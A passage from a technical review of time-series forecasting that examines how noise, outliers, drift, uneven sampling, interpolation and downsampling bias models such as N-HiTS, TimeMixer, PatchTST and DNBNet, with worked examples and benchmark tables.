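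When a spike is a real event, normalisation causes the opposite problem by removing information about its height. In an otherwise flat window of L values, it turns a single spike into √(L − 1), or 9.7 for L = 96, whether the original was 10 units high or 1,000. Tan and colleagues tested models on a series with pulses of alternating height every 96 steps. Several models with normalisation layers forecast pulses that were much too low, while TSMixer, which had no normalisation layer in this test, got the height right. iTransformer also forecast the pulses far better without its normalisation.

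### Drift and stuck readings

Averaging reduces error much less when errors persist from one reading to the next. If the errors are independent, the average of 24 hourly readings has only 4% of the error variance of a single reading. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the average has 50%. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset at all. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (2022) notes that treating persistent errors as independent can make a fitted model's parameters look more certain than they are.

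Instance normalisation doesn't remove an offset either. If every reading in the window is 0.5 °C too high, the window mean is also 0.5 °C too high and the normalised values are unchanged. The network therefore produces the same output, and the final step adds the 0.5 °C back to every forecast. When the same faulty sensor supplies the test targets, the error doesn't show up in the score.

Training on drifting data offers little protection. Suppose the noise in the worked example still has variance 0.25 but a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, like the series itself. The covariance of successive readings rises to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125, and dividing by 1.25 gives a coefficient of exactly 0.9. The coefficient is not attenuated, and the error against the true value stays at 0.39. A forecaster cannot tell the drift from the signal using this channel alone and would need a second sensor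 or a physical limit on how fast the quantity can change.

Stuck readings are in effect unflagged gaps, and using them can do more harm than ignoring the sensor. In the example without noise, with one step per hour, if the reading has been stuck for 12 hours, the model still multiplies it by 0.9. This gives an expected error of 1.35, compared with 1 for forecasting the long-run average. If a mask had marked the repeated values as missing, a suitable model could have reduced the weight to 0.9¹³ = 0.25, for an error of 0.94. Most of the avoidable error therefore comes from treating an old reading as current. If the sensor is stuck for the entire window, the window's standard deviation is zero, and a model with instance normalisation forecasts a practically flat line at the stuck value.

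### Benchmarks with a known signal

Real datasets contain an unknown amount of noise, so researchers often generate their own series to measure its effect. Tan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to trends and mixtures of sine waves, in both the training and test data. They scored 96-step forecasts against both the noisy values and the clean signal.

The gap between models can depend on whether their forecasts are scored against the noisy values or the clean signal. With noise ten times as strong as the signal, all models except N-HiTS had an MSE between 1.03 and 1.09 against the noisy values. Against the clean signal, the same models' errors ranged from 0.025 for TimesNet, a convolutional network built around a series' strongest cycles, to 0.082 for PatchTST. N-HiTS had a much larger error of 1.22.

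Tan and colleagues conclude that Transformers degrade most as noise increases. Their figures only partly support this, because iTransformer had a lower error (0.043) than DLinear (0.054) at the strongest noise. The test signals also suit some designs. PaiFilter, which came second with 0.030, applies a learned filter to the frequencies in the window. The signals consist of a few sine waves, which occupy only a few frequencies, while white noise spreads evenly over all of them, so the filter can remove most of the noise. It would have less of an advantage on a signal with sharp, irregular changes.

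The shape of the noise distribution made little difference to the ranking. Tan and colleagues tried six types of non-Gaussian noise, from uniform noise to Lévy noise, which produces occasional extreme values. PaiFilter had or tied for the lowest MSE in four of them and was within 2% of the lowest in the other two. The benchmark has no error bars, so these gaps are too small to separate the leading models.

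The models differed much more when the data contained isolated spikes. The table shows each model's MSE by the share of readings that Tan and colleagues replaced with outliers. TimeKAN splits a series into frequency bands, and N-BEATS is a stack of fully connected networks.

| Model | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| TimeKAN | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
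| PaiFilter | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| PatchTST | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| iTransformer | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| TimesNet | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| DLinear | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| TSMixer | 0.028 | 0.134 | 0.066 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| N-HiTS | 0.041 | 0.191 | 0.217 | 0.343 | 0.416 |

It is safest to compare errors within a column. The errors are calculated on normalised values, and outliers may increase the standard deviation used for normalising, which would make errors look smaller. This could explain why N-BEATS and TimeKAN seem to improve as the data get worse.

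Even so, the differences at 10% are large. TimesNet, the best model under heavy Gaussian noise, has 2.6 times PaiFilter's error, and TSMixer has almost ten times. A model's good result under Gaussian noise is therefore poor evidence that it can cope with outliers.

The outliers occur only in the first 80% of each series, so the test part contains none. The table therefore measures how much spikes harm training, and a model that scores well may still forecast badly when its input window contains a spike. The results for longer pulses are less reliable. N-HiTS had an MSE of 0.04 with one pulse, 42.4 with three and 3.9 with five, which looks more like unstable training than a steady effect of the pulses.

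In a second benchmark, *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025) trained four models on noisy synthetic data with 800 channels, scored them against the clean signal and repeated each setting nine times. They compared white noise, impulses, two kinds of noise that grow with the signal, and Brownian noise, which persists because it is a running sum of random errors. When noise and signal were equally strong, Brownian noise harmed all four models most. This fits the argument about offsets, because Brownian noise spread over 35,040 steps changes very little within a 96-step window. For all five kinds, errors fell sharply once the signal was at least ten times as strong as the noise.

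### Tests by model developers

Neither benchmark introduces its own forecaster. Most other noise tests come from papers that introduce a new model. These tests are weaker evidence because the developers choose the noise, the datasets and the competing models, and they usually know best how to tune their own model.

*Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* introduces SCPaT, a model that cuts the input window into patches of varying length that follow changes in the data. The researchers added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9 to the test sequences of ETTh1 and a weather dataset, leaving the training data unchanged. Every model's MSE rose with the noise, but SCPaT's rose less than that of PatchTST, iTransformer and TimesNet at every noise level.

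The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't specify whether the noise affected the targets as well as the inputs. If the targets were noisy too, the strongest setting would add an unavoidable 0.9² = 0.81 to every model's expected MSE.

*EIDOS* (2026), which introduces a foundation model of that name, reports that Gaussian noise of 0.8 standard deviations in the input raised the zero-shot CRPS of Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 by more than 50%, and that of EIDOS by about 31%. The strongest impulse noise more than doubled the errors of the two older models and raised that of EIDOS by about 70%. The advantage of EIDOS needs independent confirmation, but the results for Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 suggest that large-scale pretraining doesn't by itself make a forecaster robust to noise.

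## How uneven sampling intervals distort a forecast

A forecasting model can make errors even on complete and accurate data if the readings come at intervals it was not trained on. Most models receive the values in order but without timestamps, so they treat a value's position in the input window as its time.

### Position mistaken for time

Suppose a linear model trained on hourly data with a clean 24-hour cycle has learned to repeat the value 24 rows before the target. It then receives data from a sensor that reports every 90 minutes. The daily cycle now spans 16 rows, and 24 rows reach back 36 hours, or one and a half cycles, so the model forecasts a trough at every peak. Its mean squared error is four times that of always forecasting the mean.

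Smaller mismatches cause smaller errors. If the repeated value is φ degrees of the cycle away from the right one, the error is 2(1 − cos φ) times the variance. The error is 1% of the variance with a reading every 61 minutes and 27% with one every 65 minutes.

The model also gets slopes wrong. A temperature that rises by 1 °C an hour rises by 1.5 °C per row at 90-minute intervals, so it seems to rise 50% faster than it would at hourly intervals. Varying intervals can even make a steady rise seem to accelerate. If the temperature is 20, 21, 22 and 24 °C at 0, 1, 2 and 4 hours, the last step looks twice as steep as the others. A model that extends the latest trend by one row then forecasts 26 °C for hour 5, when the true value is 25 °C.

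After a long interval, a model trained on hourly data also treats an old reading as recent. In the earlier hourly series, each hour multiplies the correlation by 0.95. If the next reading comes eight hours after the last one, the best weight on the last reading is 0.95⁸ = 0.66, but the model still uses 0.95. This raises its expected squared error from 0.56 to 0.64 of the variance.

Some Transformers receive the date as an extra input, but *Continuous-Time Linear Positional Embedding for Irregular Time Series Forecasting* (2024) argues that existing ways of encoding position fail to capture irregular gaps between observations. Yan and colleagues suggest giving the model the length of each gap as an input, as some specialised architectures do.

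Uneven sampling can also cause problems for models that rely on frequencies, because the fast Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a series into cycles, assumes equal spacing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Time Series Analysis in Frequency Domain* that uneven sampling can bias the transform's estimates.

A model trained at many sampling rates could in principle recognise a 16-row cycle from the window itself. *FlowState* (Graf, Ortner et al., 2025) tested how well foundation models do this, using 15-minute data from an electricity transformer thinned to intervals of up to 135 minutes. Its model, also called FlowState, receives a scale factor based on the number of steps in a cycle, which would be 24/16 = 1.5 for the 90-minute sensor. FlowState had a lower MAE than TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and a version of Chronos-2 at most intervals, with the largest lead at uncommon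 ones. Some of the other models caught up only at common intervals such as 30 or 60 minutes, which their pretraining data probably included.

The test covers one dataset and reports errors only relative to FlowState, so it doesn't show how much each model's own error rose. Removing the rate adjustment from a small version of FlowState raised its scaled absolute error on the GIFT-Eval benchmark from 0.725 to 0.799, which is more direct evidence that the sampling rate matters.

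A lower sampling rate can also change the apparent shape of a series. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (2025) gives examples in which Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, beat an autoregressive model on a smooth series but missed the pattern when a lower sampling rate made the series zigzag.

### Resampling to a regular grid

Forecasters usually correct for uneven sampling by estimating values at evenly spaced times and forecasting from those. For example, *A physics-informed, behavior-aware digital twin for robust multimodal forecasting* (2026), which forecasts the body temperature of livestock, puts its sensor data on a one-minute grid. It uses linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two readings, but only across gaps shorter than 60 seconds.

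For a time t between readings at times a and b, linear interpolation gives:

x̂(t) = (1 − λ) x(a) + λ x(b), with λ = (t − a)/(b − a)

If the two readings have independent errors with variance s², the interpolated value has an error variance of s²[(1 − λ)² + λ²]. This is s² at the readings and s²/2 at the midpoint, so the noise level varies along the grid. Interpolation adds no new information, so averaging the midpoint value with the two readings leaves an error variance of s²/2, not the s²/3 that three independent readings would give.

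Interpolation also flattens real peaks. Suppose a 24-hour cycle peaks in the middle of an 8-hour gap. The readings four hours before and after the peak are at cos(60°), or half its height, so the straight line between them halves the peak. In general, linear interpolation across a gap of length g multiplies a cycle of period P by cos(πg/P) at the midpoint. At that point, a daily cycle keeps 97% of its height in a two-hour gap but disappears in a 12-hour gap.

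*Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in terms of frequencies. Linear interpolation acts as a filter that weakens fast cycles more than slow ones. The paper also reports that interpolation delays the faster cycles, but its formula multiplies each frequency component by a number that is never negative, which can change a cycle's height but not its timing. The delay in the paper's plot must therefore have another cause.

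Interpolation can also leak future information into a test. If a sensor reports at 11:30 and 12:30, the interpolated value for 12:00 depends on both readings, but a real forecast made at 12:00 would not have the 12:30 reading. Researchers who interpolate a whole record before cutting it into windows may therefore get test scores that are too good.

Moving each reading to the nearest grid time avoids inventing values, but it turns timing errors into value errors. For a daily temperature cycle that swings 5 °C either side of its mean, moving a reading by 12 minutes causes an error of at most 0.26 °C. For a two-hour cycle of the same size, the error can reach 3.1 °C.

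Binning, which averages all readings in each grid cell, requires a choice of cell width. Wide cells hide the timing of events within them. If a pump starts at 10:05 and stops at 10:50, an hourly average doesn't show either change, or whether the pump started before or after a pressure drop at 10:30. Narrow cells keep the order, but most of them are empty. If a sensor reports every eight hours, 479 of every 480 one-minute cells need placeholders. *ASTGI* (2025) similarly objects that dividing the timeline into fixed patches may smooth out important detail within each patch.

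A third option is to give every distinct observation time its own row. *Revitalizing Canonical Pre-Alignment for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes this method, which merges the times from all channels, fills the empty cells with placeholders and marks them with a mask. The method keeps the original values, but the table can become very long. If 20 channels each report 24 times a day and never at the same moment, the table has 480 rows a day, and 95% of its cells are empty. The rows are also no longer evenly spaced in time. *Time-IMM* therefore adds the observation times as an input when it uses this method to run ordinary forecasters on irregular data.

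### Channels on different clocks

*Towards Large-Scale Heterogeneous Data Organization for Scientific Foundation Models* (Chen, Bouchiat and colleagues) describes nuclear fusion data from more than 20 types of sensor, whose sampling rates span five orders of magnitude. The fastest sensor takes about 100,000 readings in the time the slowest takes one.

Putting channels with different sampling intervals on one grid can create false leads and lags. Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, A every hour and B every four hours, and an hourly grid repeats B's last reading until the next one. B's values are then 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours old in turn, so B appears to trail A by 1.5 hours on average. If B's location instead warmed one hour before A's, B would still appear to trail by half an hour. A model that shares information across channels could then learn to forecast B from A, even though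 B's temperature changes first.

Averages can create the opposite error, making a channel seem to lead because it contains future information. If a system labels each four-hour average with the start of its period, the midnight value includes readings up to 4 a.m., and the channel seems about two hours early.

Clock errors shift channels too. A clock that runs 1% fast gains almost an hour over a four-day window. Windmann and colleagues simulate such faults by stretching or compressing half of a window in some channels while leaving the others unchanged.

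If a model matches channels by position, feeding it each channel at its own sampling rate misaligns them in time. Ansari and colleagues explain that attention between channels in Chronos-2 combines patches with the same index. With patches of 16 readings, the sixth patch before the forecast origin covers 80 to 96 hours earlier in an hourly channel but 20 to 24 hours earlier in a 15-minute channel. The model would treat data from different days as simultaneous.

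### When the sampling rate is a signal

A regular grid can also remove the information that measurement times carry. Nurses who are worried about a patient might switch from measuring blood pressure every four hours to every 15 minutes. If the pressure stays normal, an interpolated hourly series looks nearly the same before and after the switch, so the change in measurement rate is lost. An hourly count of readings would preserve most of this information. But how often nurses take readings also depends on hospital practice, so a model trained in one hospital might treat frequent routine readings in another as a sign of trouble.

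### Measured effects

Jang and colleagues tested forecasting models on six datasets with channels sampled at different rates. They adapted four from standard benchmarks, for example by keeping wind power at five-minute intervals and solar power at 20-minute intervals. The other two contain air-quality records and data from a ship that carries liquefied natural gas. They gave linearly interpolated inputs to models that need a regular grid, and the actual readings with a mask to models built for irregular data. They scored forecasts only against actual readings and gave each channel equal weight.

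ChannelTokenFormer keeps each channel at its original sampling rate and chooses a patch length based on that rate and the channel's strongest cycle. Two days of wind data become 12 patches of 48 readings, and two days of solar data become eight patches of 18. The model uses attention to summarise each channel's patches in a few vectors, called channel tokens. It then combines information across channels through these tokens and uses them to produce the forecast. The model drops any patch that is entirely missing instead of filling it in.

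To isolate the effect of interpolation, they also modified TimeXer, a Transformer that shares information across channels, to accept the original readings. The table shows the MSE averaged over four forecast horizons.

| Dataset | ChannelTokenFormer | TimeXer, original readings | TimeXer, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1 | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.420 |
| Transformer 2 | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.381 |
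| Solar and wind | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.420 |
| Solar and wind, with missing blocks | 0.440 | 0.474 | 0.462 |

Without missing blocks, interpolation raised TimeXer's error by only 1% to 4%. This is unsurprising because the gaps were at most an hour long, and interpolating across a one-hour gap preserves 99% of a daily cycle's height at the midpoint. With missing blocks, the interpolated version was more accurate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that interpolation always does serious damage, although it could do more damage over longer gaps.

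The air-quality data are a harder case, with hourly temperature but only weekly ozone readings. FreTS and FITS, two frequency-based models given interpolated data, had errors 31% and 60% higher than ChannelTokenFormer's on these data, but only 9% and 11% higher on the first transformer dataset. Jang and colleagues attribute the larger errors to interpolation, but they didn't test either model without interpolation. On the gas-carrier data, FreTS was 70% worse than ChannelTokenFormer and FITS only 1% worse, so other differences between the models must matter too.

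The researchers compared ChannelTokenFormer with 12 other models on the solar and wind data with missing blocks. They removed blocks at random positions in each channel of the test inputs, then filled the gaps by interpolation for models that need a regular grid. The table shows the MSE for some of the models. Hi-Patch is designed for irregular series and BiTGraph for missing values.

| Model | 12.5% missing | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
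|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChannelTokenFormer | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| DLinear | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.452 | 0.478 |
| BiTGraph | 0.426 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.495 |
| Hi-Patch | 0.427 | 0.450 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| TimeXer | 0.427 | 0.442 | 0.462 | 0.514 |
| PatchTST | 0.426 | 0.456 | 0.515 | 0.593 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.436 | 0.467 | 0.531 | 0.633 |

The models' errors were similar when 12.5% of the data was missing but far apart at 50%. DLinear with simple interpolation nearly matched ChannelTokenFormer at the higher rates, though its MAE at 50% was 10% higher (0.587 against 0.533). The test somewhat favours ChannelTokenFormer, because each missing block was exactly one patch long and ChannelTokenFormer had been trained with random patches removed.

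Removing parts of ChannelTokenFormer suggests that masking missing patches gave it only a small advantage. With 37.5% of the data missing, its error rose from 0.452 to 0.458 without this masking, to 0.474 without attention between channels, and to 0.494 without patch lengths fitted to each channel's cycle and sampling rate.

Scientific data often have a wider range of sampling rates than these adapted benchmarks. In *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues find that the damage from preprocessing is large and depends on the architecture. They report that conventional benchmarks cannot reveal this damage because those benchmarks align the observations to a uniform grid in advance. They propose a benchmark that keeps the original observation times in data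 from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate science.

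## How downsampling in multi-resolution forecasters introduces bias

The previous section described channels that arrive at different sampling rates. Multi-resolution forecasters create different rates themselves by downsampling the input window, replacing each group of neighbouring values with a single value. They then combine forecasts from the original and the coarser copies. This often improves accuracy on complete, clean data, but downsampling can also introduce bias, a systematic error that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.

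### How N-HiTS and TimeMixer use coarse copies

Challu, Olivares and colleagues, in *NHITS*, describe a forecaster, N-HiTS, that consists of small fully connected networks called blocks. Each block works in four steps:

1. Max pooling keeps only the largest of every k values. With k = 8, a 96-hour window becomes 12 values.
2. The network turns these values into a few forecast points spread evenly over the horizon. Four points might cover 96 hours.
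3. Linear interpolation between the points fills in the remaining hours.
4. The block also estimates how much of its input it has explained, subtracts this estimate and passes the remainder to the next block.

The early blocks pool strongly and produce few points, so they can only forecast slow movements. Later blocks add detail, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts.

*TimeMixer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead halves the window repeatedly by averaging neighbouring pairs. For long horizons it does this three times, so a 96-step window gains copies of 48, 24 and 12 values. The model splits each copy into a trend and a seasonal part, then passes seasonal detail from finer to coarser copies and trend information from coarser to finer ones. A separate linear layer maps each copy to the full forecast horizon, and the model adds up the results.

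Coarse copies help partly because they need fewer weights. With 2,000 training examples, the earlier approximation for linear forecasters gives an overfitting error of 4.8% of the noise variance for a 96-value window and 0.6% for a 12-value copy. A coarse copy also keeps the network from fitting rapid fluctuations that it couldn't predict far ahead anyway.

The benefit is largest at long horizons. When Challu and colleagues removed both the pooling and the interpolation from N-HiTS, its MAE over five datasets rose from 0.439 to 0.468 for forecasts of 720 steps, but only from 0.239 to 0.240 for 96 steps. In TimeMixer, removing the step that combines forecasts from all the copies raised MSE by 3% on 15-minute transformer data and MAE by 13% on a road-traffic network.

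A later comparison by other researchers also favours TimeMixer on clean data. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline in *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective*, using 320 past steps on seven standard datasets. Its average MSE was lower than PatchTST's on five datasets, equal on one and 4% higher on road traffic.

### Fast cycles that turn into slow ones

Suppose the window contains a cycle with frequency f, measured in cycles per step. Averaging r neighbouring values multiplies the height of the cycle by the size of

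sin(πfr) / (r sin(πf))

This formula is the frequency response of the average. It is close to 1 for slow cycles and smaller for fast ones, but it rarely reaches zero. The coarse copy then keeps one average for every r steps, too few to represent a cycle shorter than 2r steps. Any part of such a cycle that remains after averaging appears as a slower cycle, which is called aliasing.

With r = 4 and a cycle of 5 steps, f = 0.2. Since sin(144°) equals sin(36°), the formula gives exactly 1/4. Successive averages are four steps apart, or four-fifths of a cycle, so their pattern repeats every five averages. The coarse copy therefore shows a 20-step cycle at a quarter of the original height, although the data contain no such cycle. The table gives the result for other cycles with r = 4.

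| True cycle | Share of height kept | Cycle in the coarse copy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 96% | 24 steps |
| 20 steps | 94% | 20 steps |
| 10 steps | 77% | 10 steps |
| 6 steps | 43% | 12 steps |
| 5 steps | 25% | 20 steps |
| 4 steps | 0% | none |
| 3 steps | 25% | 12 steps |

The coarse values are still correct averages, so a model could safely use them to forecast the next few four-step averages. The error arises when the model spreads its coarse forecast over individual steps, for example by interpolation, which produces a slow wave where the data have a fast one. In the 5-step example, the false wave adds about 6% of the cycle's variance to the error the model would have made by ignoring the cycle. Keeping every fourth value without averaging would leave the false wave at full height and add 100%, so averaging greatly reduces the error from aliasing but does not eliminate it.

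A 5-step cycle of height 4 and a 20-step cycle of height 1.07 can produce exactly the same averages, so a model given only the coarse copy can't distinguish them. The difference appears only when the window moves. If the forecast origin advances by one step, a real 20-step cycle moves forward by a twentieth of its length, but a false one produced by the 5-step cycle jumps back by a fifth. Successive forecasts from the coarse copy can then contradict each other.

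This can happen with ordinary hourly data. Road traffic often peaks twice a day, which adds a 12-hour cycle to the 24-hour one. TimeMixer's coarsest copy contains eight-hour averages, or three values a day. The averaging reduces the 12-hour cycle to 42% of its original height and the 24-hour cycle to 83%. At three values a day, the 12-hour cycle looks like a 24-hour cycle, so it merges with the real daily cycle.

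Aliasing provably distorts the coarse copy, but it may not worsen the final forecast, because TimeMixer also receives the original window and could learn to subtract the false cycle. If the two daily peaks always keep the same proportions, separating them is hardly necessary. The damage should be greatest when fast and slow cycles change independently.

The formula doesn't apply to N-HiTS, which uses max pooling, because the largest of several values is not a weighted sum. Max pooling instead biases values upward. If a flat signal carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the largest of four readings is on average 1.03s too high, and the largest of eight is 1.42s too high. A network can learn to correct a constant offset, but the correction will be wrong if the noise level changes after training.

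Max pooling also passes on an upward spike at full height, while averaging four values cuts it to a quarter. This may contribute to the high errors of N-HiTS in the outlier benchmark by Tan and colleagues, though they didn't test the pooling separately. On clean benchmarks, Challu and colleagues found max pooling more accurate than average pooling.

### Attempts to remove aliasing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPWMixer*, argue that average pooling mixes fast fluctuations into the trend and loses detail that the model needs. Their forecaster, DPWMixer, uses the Haar wavelet transform instead, which turns each pair of neighbouring values a and b into two numbers:

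low = (a + b)/√2

high = (a − b)/√2

Together, low and high preserve both original values, since a = (low + high)/√2 and b = (low − high)/√2. When the researchers replaced the wavelet with average pooling, MSE rose by an average of 11.8% on electricity consumption and 6.5% on 15-minute transformer data. They take this as confirmation that aliasing is harmful.

The experiment doesn't show this. The low value is the average of the pair multiplied by √2, so it contains the same false cycles that average pooling produces. The high value could separate the false cycles from the real ones, but the published algorithm computes it and passes only the low value to the next level and the forecasting network. The two versions therefore differ mainly in scale, by a factor of 1.4 at the first level and 2.8 at the third, which can affect training but not aliasing.

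The paper's baseline results also count against its explanation. On the electricity data, DPWMixer with average pooling had a mean MSE of 0.198 over the four horizons. TimeMixer also uses average pooling but had a mean MSE of 0.182, so average pooling alone can't explain DPWMixer's higher error.

Tian and colleagues give more direct evidence, although they study tokens rather than averaged copies. Tokens are the units that a model such as PatchTST compares with attention. The paper covers both patches and phase tokens, which consist of every S-th value of the window. A phase token is free of aliasing only if the series contains no cycle shorter than 2S steps, which is eight hours for hourly data with S = 4.

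Their method, TimeFT, uses a Fourier transform to split the window into frequency bands, each narrow enough to be downsampled without losing information. It shifts every band down to start at frequency zero, converts it back into a time series and then takes every S-th value. A fast cycle still ends up at a low frequency, but it is in a separate band from the slow cycles, so the two stay distinct in the model's input.

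Using TimeFT in PatchTST lowered MSE by 2.0% to 10.5% on seven datasets when forecasting 96 steps from 320 past steps. Skipping the shift, which let the fast bands alias, raised error relative to the full method by 5% on electricity data and by up to 20% on transformer data. These increases measure the effect of aliasing only within this design. Part of the increase may come from an awkward input format, because the model without the shift did worse than ordinary PatchTST on five of the seven datasets.

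Patches laid end to end contain every value in the window, and so do phase tokens taken from all S starting points. Tian and colleagues' further claim, that tokenisation destroys information the model can never recover, is therefore true of a single token but not of the full set. TimeFT's gain is more likely to come from making patterns easier to learn than from restoring lost data.

Patch length limits what a model can detect within one patch. Tian and colleagues show that a patch of P values can separate two cycles only if their frequencies differ by at least 1/P. With hourly data, a 16-step patch can't separate a daily cycle from a half-daily one, but a 32-step patch can.

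Long patches could create the opposite bias, towards slow cycles, because the network has to compress all the fast variation in a patch into one vector. If the vector is too small, training with MSE will tend to keep the components that explain the most variance, which are usually slow. This effect has not been demonstrated in foundation models. Their vectors usually have hundreds of dimensions for a patch of 16 or 32 values, so any bias towards slow cycles would have to come from training rather than from the vector's size.

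### Averages over gaps

Filling gaps with zeros shrinks a pooled average by the share of readings that are missing. It also creates false variation, because the number of gaps differs between groups. For example, if 30% of readings are missing at random from a constant 10 °C series, the averages of four readings have a standard deviation of 2.3 °C instead of zero.

Pooling, like patching, lets one missing value affect a whole group. At the same missing rate, 76% of groups of four and 94% of groups of eight contain at least one placeholder.

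With max pooling, the effect depends on the level of the signal. In standardised data, a placeholder of zero has no effect in a group that contains a positive reading. But if the readings in a group are all around −1 and one is missing, the pooled value is 0. Gaps therefore raise the troughs of the series and leave the peaks mostly unchanged.

The usual correction is to average only the observed values in each group. As with normalisation, this doesn't remove the bias if the gaps depend on the signal. If a sensor cuts out above 12 °C, for example, true temperatures of 9, 11, 13 and 15 °C give an average of 10 °C instead of 12 °C.

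Gaps at fixed times cause a similar bias if the value changes within a group. For readings of 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C, losing the last two lowers the average from 21.5 to 20.5 °C. Random gaps produce errors in both directions, which cancel over many groups, but a solar-powered sensor that shuts down every evening produces an error in the same direction every day.

The corrected averages also differ in reliability. An average based on one reading has four times the error variance of one based on four readings with independent errors. A coarse mask that records only whether a group contains any reading does not show this difference, so it is better to pass on the number of readings in each group.

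### Periods with many readings

Even without gaps or errors, a plain average can be wrong if the readings are unevenly spaced. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood value every hour for 12 hours and gets 2 each time. The value then falls to 1, and the nurse measures it every six hours for the next 36 hours. The plain mean of the 18 readings is

(12 × 2 + 6 × 1)/18 = 1.67

but the average over time is

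(12 × 2 + 36 × 1)/48 = 1.25

The plain mean is wrong because two-thirds of the readings come from the first quarter of the time. Taking ten times as many readings in both periods would still give a mean of 1.67.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Irregular Time Series Forecasting from the Perspective of Basis Functions*, show that many models for irregular series contain averages of this type. The models summarise a series with K weighted averages:

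ĉₖ = Σ xᵢφₖ(tᵢ) / Σ φₖ(tᵢ)

The basis function φₖ sets the weight given to each time. For example, if φₖ is a bump centred on the sixth hour, ĉₖ describes the values around that hour. The intended quantity, cₖ, is the same average taken over continuous time.

Their theorem limits the difference between the two. It rescales time to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that the values lie between −1 and 1 and that the L reading times are independent draws from a density p(t). If L is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ every ĉₖ differs from cₖ by at most

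(4m/a) √(2 log(4K/δ)/L) + (2m/a) ∫ |p(t) − 1| dt

m is the largest value of any basis function, and a is a lower limit on the total weight that each function gives to the series. The first term shrinks as L grows, but the second doesn't depend on L and disappears only if the readings are spread evenly.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a bias exists in every case. A constant series has no bias, however uneven its sampling. The limit can also be far above the actual bias. When the values in the nurse's example are halved to meet the theorem's conditions, the second term is 1.67, while the actual bias is 0.21.

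The proof also gives the value that the plain average approaches. If φₖ is constant, the bias equals the covariance over time between the value and the sampling density. In the original example, the bias is 1.67 − 1.25 = 0.42. The plain average is therefore too high if people measure more often when the value is high, and too low in the opposite case.

DNBNet, the forecaster Li and Chen propose, corrects the bias by dividing each reading's weight by the density p(t). It estimates the density from the number of readings near each time and learns how wide an interval to use. In the nurse's example, p is 2.67 in the first 12 hours and 0.44 afterwards, so each later reading counts six times as much as an earlier one, and the weighted average is exactly 1.25.

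The correction makes the result depend heavily on a few readings. If all 18 readings have independent errors of equal size, the weighted average has a 78% higher error variance than the plain one. When some periods have hardly any readings, the noise can outweigh the bias that the weighting removes. The weighted average also discards the information in how often the nurse measured.

The researchers tested DNBNet on weather-station records (USHCN), movement data (Human Activity), phone and wearable data from students (StudentLife), and two intensive-care datasets (PhysioNet and MIMIC). The table shows the MSE of the full model and of versions without the density weighting or without the average pooling that produces its coarse copies.

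| Dataset | DNBNet | Without density weighting | Without average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.420 |
| Human Activity | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| StudentLife | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| PhysioNet | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| MIMIC | 0.429 | 0.449 | 0.449 |

Removing the density weighting raised the error by 2% to 5% on four datasets and by 11% on USHCN, where results varied a lot between training runs. Adding the weighting to two other forecasters, KAFNet and APN, lowered their error by 1% to 6% on the intensive-care data, but on USHCN the improvements were smaller than the variation between runs. The bias is therefore real, but correcting it lowered the error only modestly in most of these tests.

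Average pooling helped DNBNet about as much as density weighting did. DNBNet pools over windows of fixed duration, which can by itself reduce the density bias. In the nurse's example, averaging over six-hour windows gives two values of 2 and six values of 1, whose mean is the correct 1.25. Averaging every six readings instead gives 2, 2 and 1, whose mean is still 1.67.

### Lost and misplaced times

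Grouping readings by count also hides how much time each group covers. In the same example, the first six readings span five hours and the last six span 30 hours. A network that receives both as groups of six may treat a change over a day as a change over a few hours.

*Learning Recursive Multi-Scale Representations for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReIMTS, a method that adds several time scales to an existing forecaster, called the backbone, without resampling or grouping by count. Every reading keeps its original time. ReIMTS might first process 48 hours of hospital data as a whole, then as two 24-hour periods and then as four 12-hour periods. At each level, it combines what the backbone learned from the longer period with what it learns from the shorter ones.

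The researchers argue that resampling erases useful patterns in the timing, as in the earlier blood-pressure example. To test whether splitting by time period matters, they split the data by number of observations instead. This raised MSE by 13% on PhysioNet, 23% and 32% on two versions of MIMIC, 39% on USHCN and 45% on Human Activity. On all five datasets, the result was also worse than when every level processed the whole record. These effects are much larger than those of density weighting and clearly support splitting by time. However, the test provides little evidence about averaging, because neither version averages readings.

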